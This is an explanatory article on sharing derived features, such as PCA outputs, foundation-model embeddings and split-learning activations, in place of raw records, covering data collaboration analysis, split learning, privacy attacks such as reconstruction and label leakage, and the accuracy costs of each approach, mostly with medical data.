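# Sharing derived features instead of raw records in distributed machine learning: what it protects and what it costs

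## What does a site share when it sends features instead of records?

Feature sharing is a way to train or run a machine-learning model on data that its holders will not hand over. Each holder, or site (a hospital, a company, someone's phone), keeps its original records and sends out features, which are numbers it has computed from those records. A function called the encoder turns X, the record of one person or event, into its features, Z. The recipient uses Z to predict a task label Y, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung.

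The features Z are usually far smaller than the records X, and they mean little to a person reading them. Someone using a computer may still infer a good deal from them. How much depends on the kind of features and what else the party holding them knows.

### Why records stay where they are

Most deep-learning models in health care are trained on a single site's data, according to Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models*. No single organisation sees a varied enough set of patients, so a model built at one hospital may do badly at the next. Pooling the sites' records would help, but *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that medical datasets are scattered because of privacy law (HIPAA in the United States, the GDPR in Europe), intellectual property and the policies of individual institutions. Sites also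 worry about who will own the pooled data and what else people might do with it.

The rules can block even modest projects. Dutch hospitals may not exchange social security numbers and similar identifiers for medical research. *Hospital Transfer Between Primary and Secondary Metabolic Bariatric Surgery in The Netherlands* explains that the national registry of weight-loss surgery therefore cannot connect the records of a patient who had a first operation in one hospital and a second in another.

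Data can be split across sites in two ways. In a horizontal partition, the sites hold data about different people. *Distributed Statistical Analyses* gives the example of Canadian provinces, each of which has the health records of its own residents. In a vertical partition, the sites hold different variables about the same people. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) uses the example of a bank that has data on what a city's residents earn and spend, and an online shop that has data on what they browse and buy. Cooperation gives horizontal sites more rows and vertical sites more columns, but vertical sites must also work out which of their rows belong to the same person.

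### From hand-picked variables to embeddings

The simplest features are variables that a person picks. Suppose several hospitals want to compare two drugs, and each has dozens of background facts about every patient that influence which drug the patient gets. A hospital can reduce these facts to a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with that background would get the first drug rather than the second. *Data integration in causal inference* describes studies in which each site sends only the treatment, the outcome and this score for every patient, and others in which each site sends counts of patients per group. A site can also send no patient rows at all. For *Association Between Endometriosis and Autoimmune Thyroid Disease*, 12 Korean hospitals ran the same script on their own records and returned only summary statistics.

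Hand-picking works if somebody knows beforehand which variables matter. Linear compression, which replaces many variables with a few weighted sums of them, requires less prior knowledge. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method, chooses the weights so that the sums keep as much as possible of the variation between records. The result is Z = WᵀX, where W is the table of weights. If X has 100 variables and W has 10 columns, ten numbers leave the site for each record. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) applies this to accounting. Organisations that want to detect irregular entries together first compress their bookkeeping data, for instance with PCA. Each organisation may choose its own W and keep it secret, and the analyst then has to convert the differently compressed tables to a common form (data collaboration analysis).

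Photographs and sound require a more flexible method than weighted sums. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, so a site can run the first layers and send their output. When hospitals divide a network with a server in this way, it is called split learning. If the network was trained for a single task, its features tend to favour information useful for that task. *Privacy Adversarial Network* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a shopper who photographs a packet of tea bags with a phone to find out where to buy it, and accidentally captures a face in the background. The shop only needs to recognise the product, so the phone runs the encoder and sends only features meant for that purpose.

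A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, and its outputs, called embeddings, can be reused for many tasks. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, ran such a model on more than 370,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and released an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each image. Anyone with access can train a small classifier on these embeddings without special hardware. In *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* (2025), every site runs the same pretrained image model, DINOv2, on its own medical images. Using the same encoder makes embeddings from different hospitals directly comparable, but it also means that every site knows which encoder produced them.

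The further one goes from hand-picked variables, the harder it gets to see what one is giving away. A data manager can look at three columns headed "treatment", "outcome" and "score" and decide whether to release them. Nobody can look at 4,096 decimals and tell whether the patient's sex is in there. (The repository that hosts the Boston embeddings gives them only to credentialed users who sign a data use agreement.)

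In federated learning, the better-known alternative, each site trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends the model updates to a server, which averages them. A site that shares features sends numbers derived from each record instead, and the recipient trains its part of the model on them.

### Training and prediction

Sites share features at two stages, training and prediction. To train a model, a site sends Z for many past records, usually with Y, because the recipient needs examples with known answers. In *Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data* (2026), the sites do this only once. To get a prediction, a site or a phone sends Z for a new case whose Y is not yet known, and the recipient predicts it.

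Horizontal sites can often stop sharing after training, because each can run its own copy of the finished model on its own patients. Vertical sites usually can't, since each has only some of the columns the model needs. *HASSLE* (2025), a paper on attacks against such systems, describes the common arrangement, in which every party sends embeddings to the one that owns the labels, both throughout training and for each prediction. A leak that looks tolerable in a one-off release may matter more when sites keep sending features as long as the model is in use.

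Training and prediction also differ in what the recipient learns about Y. A training release often includes the true label, while at prediction time the recipient has only its own estimate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of releasing chest X-ray embeddings, tests an attacker who knows the true Y whether or not the release includes it. This is the cautious choice, because such an attacker has at least as much information as any real release would provide.

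### Three harms

Attribute inference means predicting a private attribute S that the features are not supposed to disclose. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a service that infers a person's race from a face image they submitted to prove their identity. The attacker needs examples of features for which S is known, fits a predictor to them, and applies it to everyone else's features.

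Reconstruction means recovering an approximation of X from Z. An attacker who can run the encoder feeds it many pictures, collects the matching features and trains a second network to turn features back into pictures. Liu and colleagues measure the leak by the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, with a smaller difference meaning a worse leak. Reconstruction is the broadest of the harms because a good enough copy of the photograph shows the face, the room and anything else in the frame.

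Re-identification means matching features to the person or record they came from. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, imagine a patient who has had brain scans at two clinics. One clinic releases embeddings of its scans. An attacker who has scans from the other clinic runs them through the same encoder and looks for the closest match. If the attacker's scans have names attached, the match also puts a name to the released embedding. If they don't, the attacker still learns that two records belong to one person. Bajar and colleagues call this linkage and count it separately.

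Most people fear the combination of these harms, but each can occur alone. An attacker may infer the sex of the patient in row 212 without knowing who the patient is, or identify the patient without learning anything new about them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) sets three slightly different criteria in its draft guidelines on anonymisation: no record has a unique combination of values, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Data that fails a criterion is not automatically personal data, but it needs further analysis. Embeddings will nearly always need this analysis, because two people are very unlikely to share the same 4,096 numbers.

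### Who might attack, and with what

The recipient is the obvious potential attacker. It is allowed to have the features, often has Y as well, and may simply be curious. In Stadler and colleagues' work, the attacker is the service provider, which receives data for one purpose and uses it for another.

The attacker could also be another participating site, which is easier to overlook. In He and colleagues' scenario, hospitals share chest X-ray embeddings for detecting a collapsed lung, and the private attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of earlier invasive treatment. A hospital in the group can look up which of its own patients had tubes, train a model to predict this from their embeddings, and run it on the embeddings from every other hospital.

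Outsiders can also get the features, through a public release or a leak. The EDPB's list of people a data holder may have to consider includes rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. Motives are hard to demonstrate and can change. It does not treat a contractual promise as equal to a legal ban, so a data use agreement can support technical protection but is a poor substitute for it.

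An attacker's power depends heavily on whether it has the encoder. Liu and colleagues assume it does, because the encoder ships with an app to every user's phone. If the encoder is a public foundation model, anyone can get it. An attacker with the encoder can make its own training examples by encoding scans from any source, without inside knowledge of the released rows. Without the encoder, it must already know S for some people in the release, which is hard for an outsider but easy for a participating hospital.

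### One thousand patients

An invented example helps show what counts as a leak. A group of hospitals has 1,000 patients. Half have diagnosis Y, which the recipient is allowed to predict. S is a treatment that patients would rather keep private, and it is much more common among those with the diagnosis.

| | Had treatment S | No treatment S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis Y | 400 | 100 | 500 |
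| No diagnosis | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Utility is how well the recipient can predict Y from Z. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of it when one answer is much more common than the other. In the New Zealand X-ray collection that He and colleagues use, 1,423 of 19,237 images show a chest tube, so a program that always answers "no tube" is right 93% of the time. Papers in this field therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The model gives every patient a score, and the AUROC is the probability that, in a random pair of patients, one with the diagnosis and one without, the patient with the diagnosis has the higher score. A tie counts as half. A perfect model gets 1, while guessing or always giving the same answer gets 0.5. In He and colleagues' tests on unprotected embeddings, a simple linear classifier reached 0.907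 for a collapsed lung, so it ranked about 91 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

The same measure works for attacks, with S in place of Y. An attacker who sees no features and knows only each patient's diagnosis can score patients 1 if they have the diagnosis and 0 if they don't. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of a treated and an untreated patient. The treated patient has the higher score in 400 × 400 = 160,000 of them, and the scores tie in 80,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.8.

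Attributes can be just as closely linked in real data. In the New Zealand collection, 39% of the images with a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, compared with about 1% of the other images.

### The least-privilege hope

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described a computer security rule for limiting damage, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In feature sharing, the corresponding hope is that encoders can find features that serve the task and reveal nothing else. A shop could then recognise the tea without seeing the face, and a hospital could share what is needed to detect a collapsed lung without revealing the rest of the patient's history.

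"Nothing else" can't be taken literally, because the diagnosis itself reveals something about treatment. A recipient who correctly predicts the diagnosis of all 1,000 patients can guess "treated" for everyone who has it and "untreated" for everyone who doesn't, and will be right about 800 of them. No encoder can prevent this while still letting the recipient predict the diagnosis. Stadler and colleagues therefore require only that Z add nothing to what Y already reveals. The recipient may know that a patient with the diagnosis has an 80% chance of having been treated, but it should have no way to tell the 400 treated patients from the 100 untreated ones. This may be possible for one named attribute, but Stadler and colleagues proved that it is impossible for every attribute at once if the features are useful and the task labels carry some uncertainty.

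## How is one model trained on features from several sites?

A model that trains on features treats each column as one quantity. If the third column roughly measures heart size at one hospital and patient age at another, stacking the two tables produces a column with no consistent meaning. The sites therefore need a common coordinate system. They can all run the same encoder. They can keep their encoders secret and let the recipient work out how to convert between the outputs, as in data collaboration analysis. Or they can train the encoder and the model together over a network, as in split learning.

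### One public encoder

In the simplest arrangement, the sites agree on a public foundation model and keep its weights fixed. Each site i runs the model on its own records and sends the resulting features Z_i and the task labels Y_i to a recipient. The recipient combines the rows from all sites into one table, trains a small classifier h on it and sends h back. For a new patient, a site runs the foundation model and then applies h to the features. Each site sends its data only once. The recipient can later reuse the features for another task without asking the sites, which is convenient but also a concern.

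Pooling features like this can make a model much more accurate. In *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*, Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues (2026) tested it on face photographs, though their encoder was a linear map, not a foundation model. Ten sites each had photographs of 100 people, and all used the same public map to turn each photograph's 12,288 pixel values into 400 numbers. The task was to tell whether the person was smiling. Models were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on smiling and on unsmiling faces, so guessing gets 50%. On the CelebA collection, models trained at single sites reached 61.9%, while one model trained on every site's features reached 84%. On the VGGFace2 collection, the gain was smaller, from 71.9% to 80.5%.

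The trouble is that everybody has the encoder. Nosaka and colleagues also let an attacker rebuild photographs from the features and pick the matching person out of ten candidates, using a different photograph of each. The attacker was right 56% of the time on CelebA and 60% on VGGFace2, where guessing would give 10%. (The sites had applied a common secret rotation to their 400 numbers, but one site gave it away.)

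### Private compressions and shared anchors

Imakura and Sakurai (2019) proposed in *Data collaboration analysis for distributed datasets* that each site use a different encoder and keep it secret. For instance, a site might run PCA on its own patients, which gives weights that no other site has. The same patient would then get different features at different hospitals, so the recipient, whom this literature calls the analyst, needs a way to convert these features to a common form.

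The conversion relies on anchors. An anchor dataset A is a table of public or made-up records with the same columns as the real ones. All the sites hold a copy and the analyst doesn't. With one record per row, the weighted sums from the previous section become Z_i = X_i W_i, and the procedure goes like this:

1. The sites agree on A.
2. Site i computes Z_i = X_i W_i from its real records and B_i = A W_i from the anchors. It sends Z_i, B_i and Y_i to the analyst and keeps W_i.
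3. The analyst puts the anchor features side by side and takes the singular value decomposition [B_1 B_2 … B_c] = UΣVᵀ. This writes the wide table as a combination of perpendicular patterns (the columns of U) with strengths given by Σ. The analyst keeps the k strongest columns of U and calls them T. Each row of T is a consensus position for one anchor record.
4. For each site, the analyst finds the matrix G_i that brings B_i G_i as close as possible to T in the least-squares sense. The solution is G_i = B_i⁺T, where B_i⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a stand-in for the inverse that also works for tables that aren't square.
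5. The analyst converts the real features to Z_i G_i, stacks them, and trains h on the result.
6. Site i gets G_i and h back. It can now make its own predictions for new patients by computing h(xW_i G_i), and doesn't need to send anything more.

This works because row 17 of every B_i describes the same anchor record. The analyst never sees that record, but can see the features each site derived from it.

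### Two sites and a quarter turn

Suppose each record has two numbers and neither site compresses anything. Site 1 sends its numbers as they are. Site 2 rotates each record by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). There are two anchor records. To check the method, we follow one patient whose record exists at both sites.

| Original | Features at site 1 | Features at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
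| Anchor (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Patient (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |

If the analyst stacked the features, the patient would look like two different people. The analyst instead puts the anchor features side by side, which gives the rows (2, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1, 0). These rows are perpendicular, so in the decomposition U is the identity matrix (up to signs) and the strengths are the rows' lengths, √8 and √2. The target T therefore has the first anchor at (1, 0) and the second at (0, 1).

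For site 1, G_1 has to turn (2, 0) into (1, 0) and leave (0, 1) unchanged, so it halves the first number. For site 2, G_2 has to turn (0, 2) into (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (½, 0) does this, turning any (a, b) into (b/2, −a). G_1 then turns the patient's features from site 1, (4, 3), into (2, 3), and G_2 turns the features from site 2, (−3, 4), into (2, 3) as well. The analyst has matched the two copies without ever learning the original numbers.

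Skipping the conversion hurts performance in practice. When Nosaka and colleagues gave each site its own rotation and stacked the results without converting them, the score on CelebA was 69.1% with ten sites but only 61.2% with fifty, even though the fifty sites had five times as many people.

The match in the example is perfect because a rotation loses no information, but real compression loses some. Imakura, Bogdanova and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy and Privacy Evaluations of Collaborative Data Analysis*, proved that the method gives exactly the same predictions as pooling equally compressed records if all the W_i span the same space and the anchors are varied enough. Sites can mix their weighted sums differently, but they have to keep the same information. If one hospital's compression discards blood pressure, no G_i can recover it.

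### How close it comes to pooling

In a handwritten-digit experiment in the same 2021 paper, ten sites had 100 images each, and each site used its own PCA to reduce every image to 25 numbers. Data collaboration reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for training on the pooled original images and 75.5% for a site training alone.

Imakura, Sakurai and colleagues (2022), in *Non-readily identifiable data collaboration analysis for multiple datasets including personal information*, moved to clinical data. Four sites had ten patients each, and the task was to predict whether the time until an event, such as death, would exceed a set number of days. The scores are AUROCs, averaged over 20 trials:

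| Dataset | Single site | Data collaboration | Pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Kidney catheters | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Lung cancer | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Biliary cholangitis (a liver disease) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Lung cancer in veterans | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Data collaboration beats pooling in four of the five rows, but with 40 training patients and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Compression may also help a model that has very few examples, as Imakura and colleagues suggest. The gain over a single site is more believable, though a model trained on ten patients is a very weak baseline.

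Those scores also depended on rather informative anchors. Each site simplified its own patient table (using a low-rank approximation), added a little random noise, and shared the result with all the other sites, which built the anchors from these tables. The sites were therefore sharing approximate copies of real records. Random anchors, which the digit experiment used, avoid this, but realistic anchors tend to work better. Suetake, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) found in *Nonlinear Data Integration via Kernel Methods for Data Collaboration Analysis* that generating anchors from a greater variety of real examples raised accuracy more than generating more anchors from the same examples.

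Other researchers have adapted the method to different kinds of analysis. *Estimating Covariate-balanced Survival Curve in Distributed Data Environment using Data Collaboration Quasi-Experiment* uses aligned features to estimate propensity scores, and *A new type of federated clustering* (2025) uses them to group similar records. In *Data collaboration for causal inference from limited medical testing and medication data* (2025), each site sends the analyst compressed features along with every patient's uncompressed treatment and outcome, so the compression doesn't hide those two values.

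*FedDCL* (Imakura and Sakurai, 2024) describes a version for hospitals whose data servers can't stay online. Each hospital sends its features once to a regional server, and the regional servers then do federated learning together. In tests with 20 institutions in five groups, on six datasets that included intensive-care records, the method did about as well as ordinary federated learning and much better than training at one institution.

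### What a disloyal site can give away

The 2021 paper calls the protection a "double privacy layer". The first layer is that nobody outside the site knows its compression f_i. The second is that even someone who steals f_i can't recover the exact record, because compression has discarded part of it.

The first layer fails as soon as one site helps the analyst. If site 1 in the example above shares the anchors, the analyst learns that site 2 turned (2, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). Only a 90-degree rotation does both, so the analyst can reverse it to turn (−3, 4) back into the patient's record, (4, 3). This requires no mistake by site 2, and site 2 can't detect it.

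In general, the analyst can use B_i = A W_i to calculate W_i = A⁺B_i if the anchors contain enough independent rows, which the sites usually ensure. Nosaka and colleagues proved that for rotations (with or without a shift) this recovers every other site's records exactly. Adding noise to Z_i doesn't hide the rotation, because the anchor features are still clean. The analyst can therefore undo the rotation, and only the noise protects the records.

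Imakura and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that an analyst and a site together can work out f_i, and they relied on the second layer for the remaining protection. Their own test showed that this protection can be weak. They assumed that an attacker had stolen a site's PCA weights and average image, and used them to rebuild every digit. The smallest relative error was about 0.000007, so they recovered at least one image almost perfectly.

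They also tried removing the images that were easiest to rebuild. Dropping every image with a relative error below 0.2 left an average of 56 of the 100 images at each site, and accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.3%. With a threshold of 0.5, only 16 images remained and accuracy was 81.4%, still better than a site working alone with all 100. This trade is reasonable if a site has records to spare, but less attractive for rare diseases, where the shortage of patients was the reason to collaborate.

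Even a partial leak of the anchors can let the analyst rebuild recognisable images from their features. Suetake and colleagues gave the analyst 300 anchor images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, then had it rebuild images of the digits 3 to 9 from their features. They counted a rebuilt image as a success if a separate classifier could identify the digit. With PCA and 64 numbers per image, the classifier identified 83% of the rebuilt images, while accuracy on the actual task was 86%.

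Nonlinear compression makes the attack harder. On pictures of clothing, a nonlinear relative of PCA called kernel PCA cut the attacker's success rate from 69% to 45%, and task accuracy hardly changed (71.7% instead of 72.0%). On digits, UMAP, a method that places similar records near each other, cut the attacker's success rate to 15%, about what one would get by guessing the same digit every time. But task accuracy also fell, from 86% to 60%. Suetake and colleagues tried only two linear attacks and a small neural network, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

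UMAP also breaks the alignment step. Each site's map distorts the data nonlinearly in a different way, and a matrix G_i can rotate and stretch features but can't undo those distortions. With the usual linear methods, sites using UMAP often ended up with worse models than they could have trained alone. Suetake and colleagues replaced G_i with a nonlinear map, fitted to the anchors by kernel regression, and added a step that keeps anchors with the same label close together. Together, these changes raised accuracy on digit images from 51% to 59% when each image was represented by 16 numbers. However, the fitting time grows with the cube of the number of anchors.

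The double layer also doesn't stop the analyst from inferring patients' private attributes. Imakura and colleagues explicitly left this out of their analysis, which covers only recovery of the records themselves. Alignment puts every site's patients in one space so that a predictor trained on one site's patients works on another's. If one site tells the analyst the private attribute S for its own patients, the analyst can therefore infer S for everybody else without the anchors or any W_i, just as a participating hospital could with chest tubes.

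### Noise on the anchors

The alignment and the attack both use the anchor features, so Nosaka and colleagues added noise to them and left the patients' features unchanged. A colluding analyst can then only estimate a site's rotation, and the records it rebuilds are distorted. The noise also makes the honest analyst's alignment worse, so its usefulness depends on whether it degrades the attack more than the alignment.

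They tuned the noise until the attacker picked the right face out of ten less than 15% of the time. With ten sites on CelebA, adding noise to the anchors gave an average task accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 63.8% for adding it to the patients' features. On VGGFace2 the figures were 73.7% and 68.6%. When they allowed the attacker to succeed more often, the two methods had similar accuracy, and on VGGFace2 adding noise to the features was slightly more accurate at the highest leakage.

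This is an improvement against the attack Nosaka and colleagues tested, but it comes without a guarantee. Z_i still contains the exact distances between patients within a site, and they describe the leakage they measured as a lower bound. They didn't test several sites colluding.

### What "non-readily identifiable" adds

The 2022 paper on clinical data addresses a legal concern. Japanese law counts information as personal if someone can readily collate it with other information to identify a person. In ordinary data collaboration, the site itself can do this because it keeps f_i to make predictions. It can run f_i on a named patient's record and look for the matching row in the shared table.

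The "non-readily identifiable" version removes that ability. Each site multiplies its PCA weights by a random matrix, computes its features and shuffles the rows together with their labels. It then erases the random matrix, the compression and the shuffle order before sending anything. Running the same program again gives completely different features, so the site can no longer match its patients to the rows it sent.

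After f_i is erased, the site needs another way to make predictions. The analyst runs the finished model on the site's anchor features and returns a predicted label for every anchor record. The site still has the original anchor records, so it trains an ordinary model to predict those labels from the records and uses that model on new patients. On all five clinical datasets, the AUROC was within 0.01 of that of the ordinary version of the method.

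It doesn't protect against collusion, however. Imakura and colleagues note that a site and the analyst can together rebuild that site's compression. Any other site could also help the analyst rebuild it, because all the sites hold the same anchors. The other site couldn't attach names to the rows without further information, but it could help the analyst recover what the compression kept of each record.

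### Split learning

In data collaboration, each site chooses its compression before anyone trains a model, so it may discard information needed for the task. Split learning instead trains the encoder for the task. The sites run the lower layers of a neural network, and a server runs the upper layers. One training step works as follows.

The site runs a small batch of records X through its layers to get the features Z, also called activations or "smashed data", and sends Z and the labels Y to the server. The server runs Z through its own layers, compares the predictions with Y, and computes the loss L, which measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works backwards through its layers to find how each weight should change. The last step gives the gradient ∂L/∂Z, which describes how the loss would change if each feature were slightly larger. The server sends this gradient to the site,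 which continues the calculation backwards through its own layers and updates them.

In the original scheme, one site trains for a while and then passes the weights of its lower layers to the next. This is slow with many sites. Li and colleagues used a faster variant in which all sites train in parallel and a second server averages their lower layers. The second server must not cooperate with the main one, because it has the encoder and the main server has the features.

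In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues randomly divided each of five health datasets among five sites. Three datasets contained medical images, and two contained health records. They used records from eICU, a public collection, to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care within 15 days, and records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict whether a patient would go home or to another facility the next day. For the records, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits outcomes that only a minority of patients have.

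| Task | Measure | Pooled | Federated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of colon tissue | Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Organ in a CT scan | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Type of blood cell | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Return to intensive care | Precision-recall area | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Discharge the next day | Precision-recall area | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Split learning comes within about three points of pooling the data on images and one point on health records. The comparison has no scores for models trained at a single site, so it doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by joining. Dividing the data at random also made the five sites more alike than real hospitals are.

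The sites had much less computing to do than in federated learning, at least for images, where each site's part of the network had fewer than 3,000 of the roughly 235,000 weights. But the sites had to communicate constantly, because they exchanged features and gradients with the server for every batch. Over the 50 passes through the data in these experiments, the server repeatedly received features for the same patient, each time from a slightly different encoder.

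Li and colleagues argue that the server has trouble reconstructing records because it doesn't know the lower layers, but they didn't test this with an attack. They compared the methods by counting how many numbers each one reveals per record, which they said isn't a rigorous measure of privacy. They also warned that collusion between the server and a single site would greatly weaken the protection. Every site has essentially the same lower layers, so any one site could give them to the server, which could then train a reconstruction network on similar images from elsewhere. Data collaboration has the same weakness, except that the colluding site would give the server the anchors instead of the lower layers.

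### When sites hold different variables

Both methods also work for a vertical partition, such as the one between the bank and the online shop, once the parties have matched their rows.

For data collaboration, *Interpretable collaborative data analysis on distributed data* (Imakura, Inaba and colleagues, 2020) splits the anchor table by column as well. The bank and the shop each compress their own columns of the anchors. The analyst joins their features side by side and treats the result as one site's features. If there are several such pairs, say one in each city, the analyst aligns the joined tables with G_i as before.

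The parties can also get a model that people can read. The analyst predicts labels for the anchors, and each party fits a decision tree to the complete anchor table. The shop can then see which bank variables matter, although it would need a customer's bank data to run the tree on that customer.

In split learning, the bank and the shop each train their own lower layers. The server joins their features, makes a prediction, and sends each party the gradient for its features. Often one party, here the bank, owns the labels and doesn't want the other to know them, but the gradients can reveal them.

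Suppose the model predicts whether a customer will default on a loan, and the server has one layer that computes a probability p from a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. With the standard loss function, the gradient for one customer's features is (p − y)w, where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model might predict p = 0.05 for everyone. The gradient is then −0.95w for a customer who defaulted and 0.05w for one who didn't. The shop can sort its customers into these two groups without receiving any labels, because the defaulters' gradients point in the opposite direction from the others and are 19 times as long.

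With more layers on the server, w is no longer the same for every customer, so the pattern is less regular. But each gradient still contains the factor p − y, which is always negative for customers who defaulted and positive for the rest. Averaging the gradients over a batch would hide each customer's sign, but the shop needs a separate gradient for each customer to train its layers.

### A server that sends the wrong gradients

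The discussion so far assumes that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A dishonest server can do more, because a site in split learning updates its encoder using the gradients the server sends and can't easily check that they come from the agreed task.

A malicious server could reconstruct a site's private images from the features it shares. The server first collects similar public images, such as chest X-rays from an open collection, and uses them to train its own encoder and a decoder that turns the features back into images. When the site joins, the server ignores the task and instead trains another network to tell the site's features from its own. It then sends the site gradients that make the two harder to tell apart. The site's encoder gradually learns to produce features like the server's, until the server's decoder can turn them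 back into images. The server doesn't need help from other sites or access to the site's weights.

A site might notice that the model isn't improving at its task, but only if it can see the predictions. A server could make this harder to spot by mixing in some gradients from the real task. A frozen encoder prevents the attack because nothing the server sends can change it. Data collaboration analysis also prevents it, because each site fixes its compression before sending anything.

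## Where is accuracy lost?

Sharing features can lower accuracy even before anyone adds privacy protection. A site computes the features Z from the records X, so Z can't contain any information about the task label Y that X doesn't. With unlimited training data, a recipient could never predict Y better from features than from records. But when data is limited, features can improve accuracy even though they lose information. A model trained on 200 X-rays of a million pixels each may well do worse than one trained on 768 well-chosen numbers from each image. It takes an experiment to find out whether the lost information or the easier learning has the larger effect.

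The losses have four main causes: compression discards the signal, the task changes, the sites differ, or the recipient can't adjust the encoder.

### Compression can discard the signal

Suppose each record has two independent numbers. The first has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the diagnosis. The second has a variance of 1, and a patient has the diagnosis exactly when it is positive. A site uses PCA to compress each record to one number, Z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. The variance of Z is 100w₁² + w₂², and PCA maximizes this by choosing w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Z then keeps 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but the recipient's AUROC is 0.5. Choosing w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would have kept about 1% of the variance and given an AUROC of 1.

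PCA fails here because it doesn't use Y. Rescaling both numbers to the same variance would remove the first one's advantage, but it would not make PCA favor the second. Keeping both numbers solves the problem in this example, but a site with 100 variables has to choose how many components to keep, and the share of variance kept is a poor guide to that choice.

Image encoders can lose small details in a similar way. Most image foundation models cut a picture into small square patches, compute a list of numbers for each patch, and then combine these into one list, or embedding, for the whole image. A spot that covers one or two patches may hardly affect the result. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* by adding a fine grid pattern, similar to early lung scarring, to about 0.1% of an X-ray. A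 linear classifier given the right window of raw pixels recognised the pattern almost perfectly. With whole-image embeddings from five encoders, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.527, where 0.5 is chance.

Muthyala and colleagues found the same problem with real disease, using 3,543 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around lesions. Nodules, small round spots that can be early lung cancer, typically covered about 0.2% of the image. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.854 for the larger nodules and 0.611 for the smaller ones. Small lesions are harder to see anyway, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the embedding lost them. But when the researchers averaged only the patches inside the radiologists' boxes, the AUROC was at least 0.899 for every encoder and lesion type, and the gap between small and large lesions mostly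 disappeared. The encoders had therefore captured the lesions, but that information was lost when the whole image was summarised.

A recipient can't use this fix directly, because it doesn't know where the lesions are. A site could send all the patch features instead of the summary, but that would hardly compress the data. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) gives RAD-DINO's output as 37 × 37 patches with 768 numbers each, which is about 1.05 million numbers for an image of 268,000 pixels.

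The loss on nodules is also easy to miss if a hospital tests its embeddings only on heart size. On one large public collection, the same five encoders detected an enlarged heart with AUROCs of 0.818 to 0.913.

### A new task may need different features

An encoder trained to detect a collapsed lung isn't trained to preserve information about the size of the heart. Some may remain by accident, but a recipient who later wants to study heart disease can't rely on that. Narrow features are attractive for privacy, as in the example of the shopper's tea bags, but the sites have to repeat the process for each new task.

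General embeddings are supposed to avoid this. Nguyen (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Data Privacy in Distributed Environments with Non-Parametric Federated Learning*, argues that they often do better than features from task-specific models and work well when the data change. Their performance seems to depend on the encoder's training data. Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, tested several encoders on a task they had not been trained for, telling dividing cells from lookalikes in microscope images of tumours. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how aggressive some cancers are. The data came from 32 slides of a skin tumour in dogs, with 44,880 dividing cells and 27,965 lookalikes.

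| Encoder | What it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, frozen | Labelled everyday photographs | 0.69 |
| DINOv3 (small version), frozen | Unlabelled web images | 0.68 |
| Six pathology models, frozen | Unlabelled tissue images | 0.81–0.85 |
| ResNet50, retrained | Everyday photographs, then this task | 0.87 |

"Frozen" means that the encoder's weights stayed fixed and only a linear classifier learned the task. ResNet50 lost 18 points when it had to use features meant for everyday objects. DINOv3 is a general-purpose encoder and did no better, although a larger version might have. The pathology models recovered most of the loss without having been trained on labelled cells. (Ammeling and colleagues give the same frozen scores, to two decimals, for a second collection. One of their two tables may contain a copying error, so it is safer to count this as one result.)

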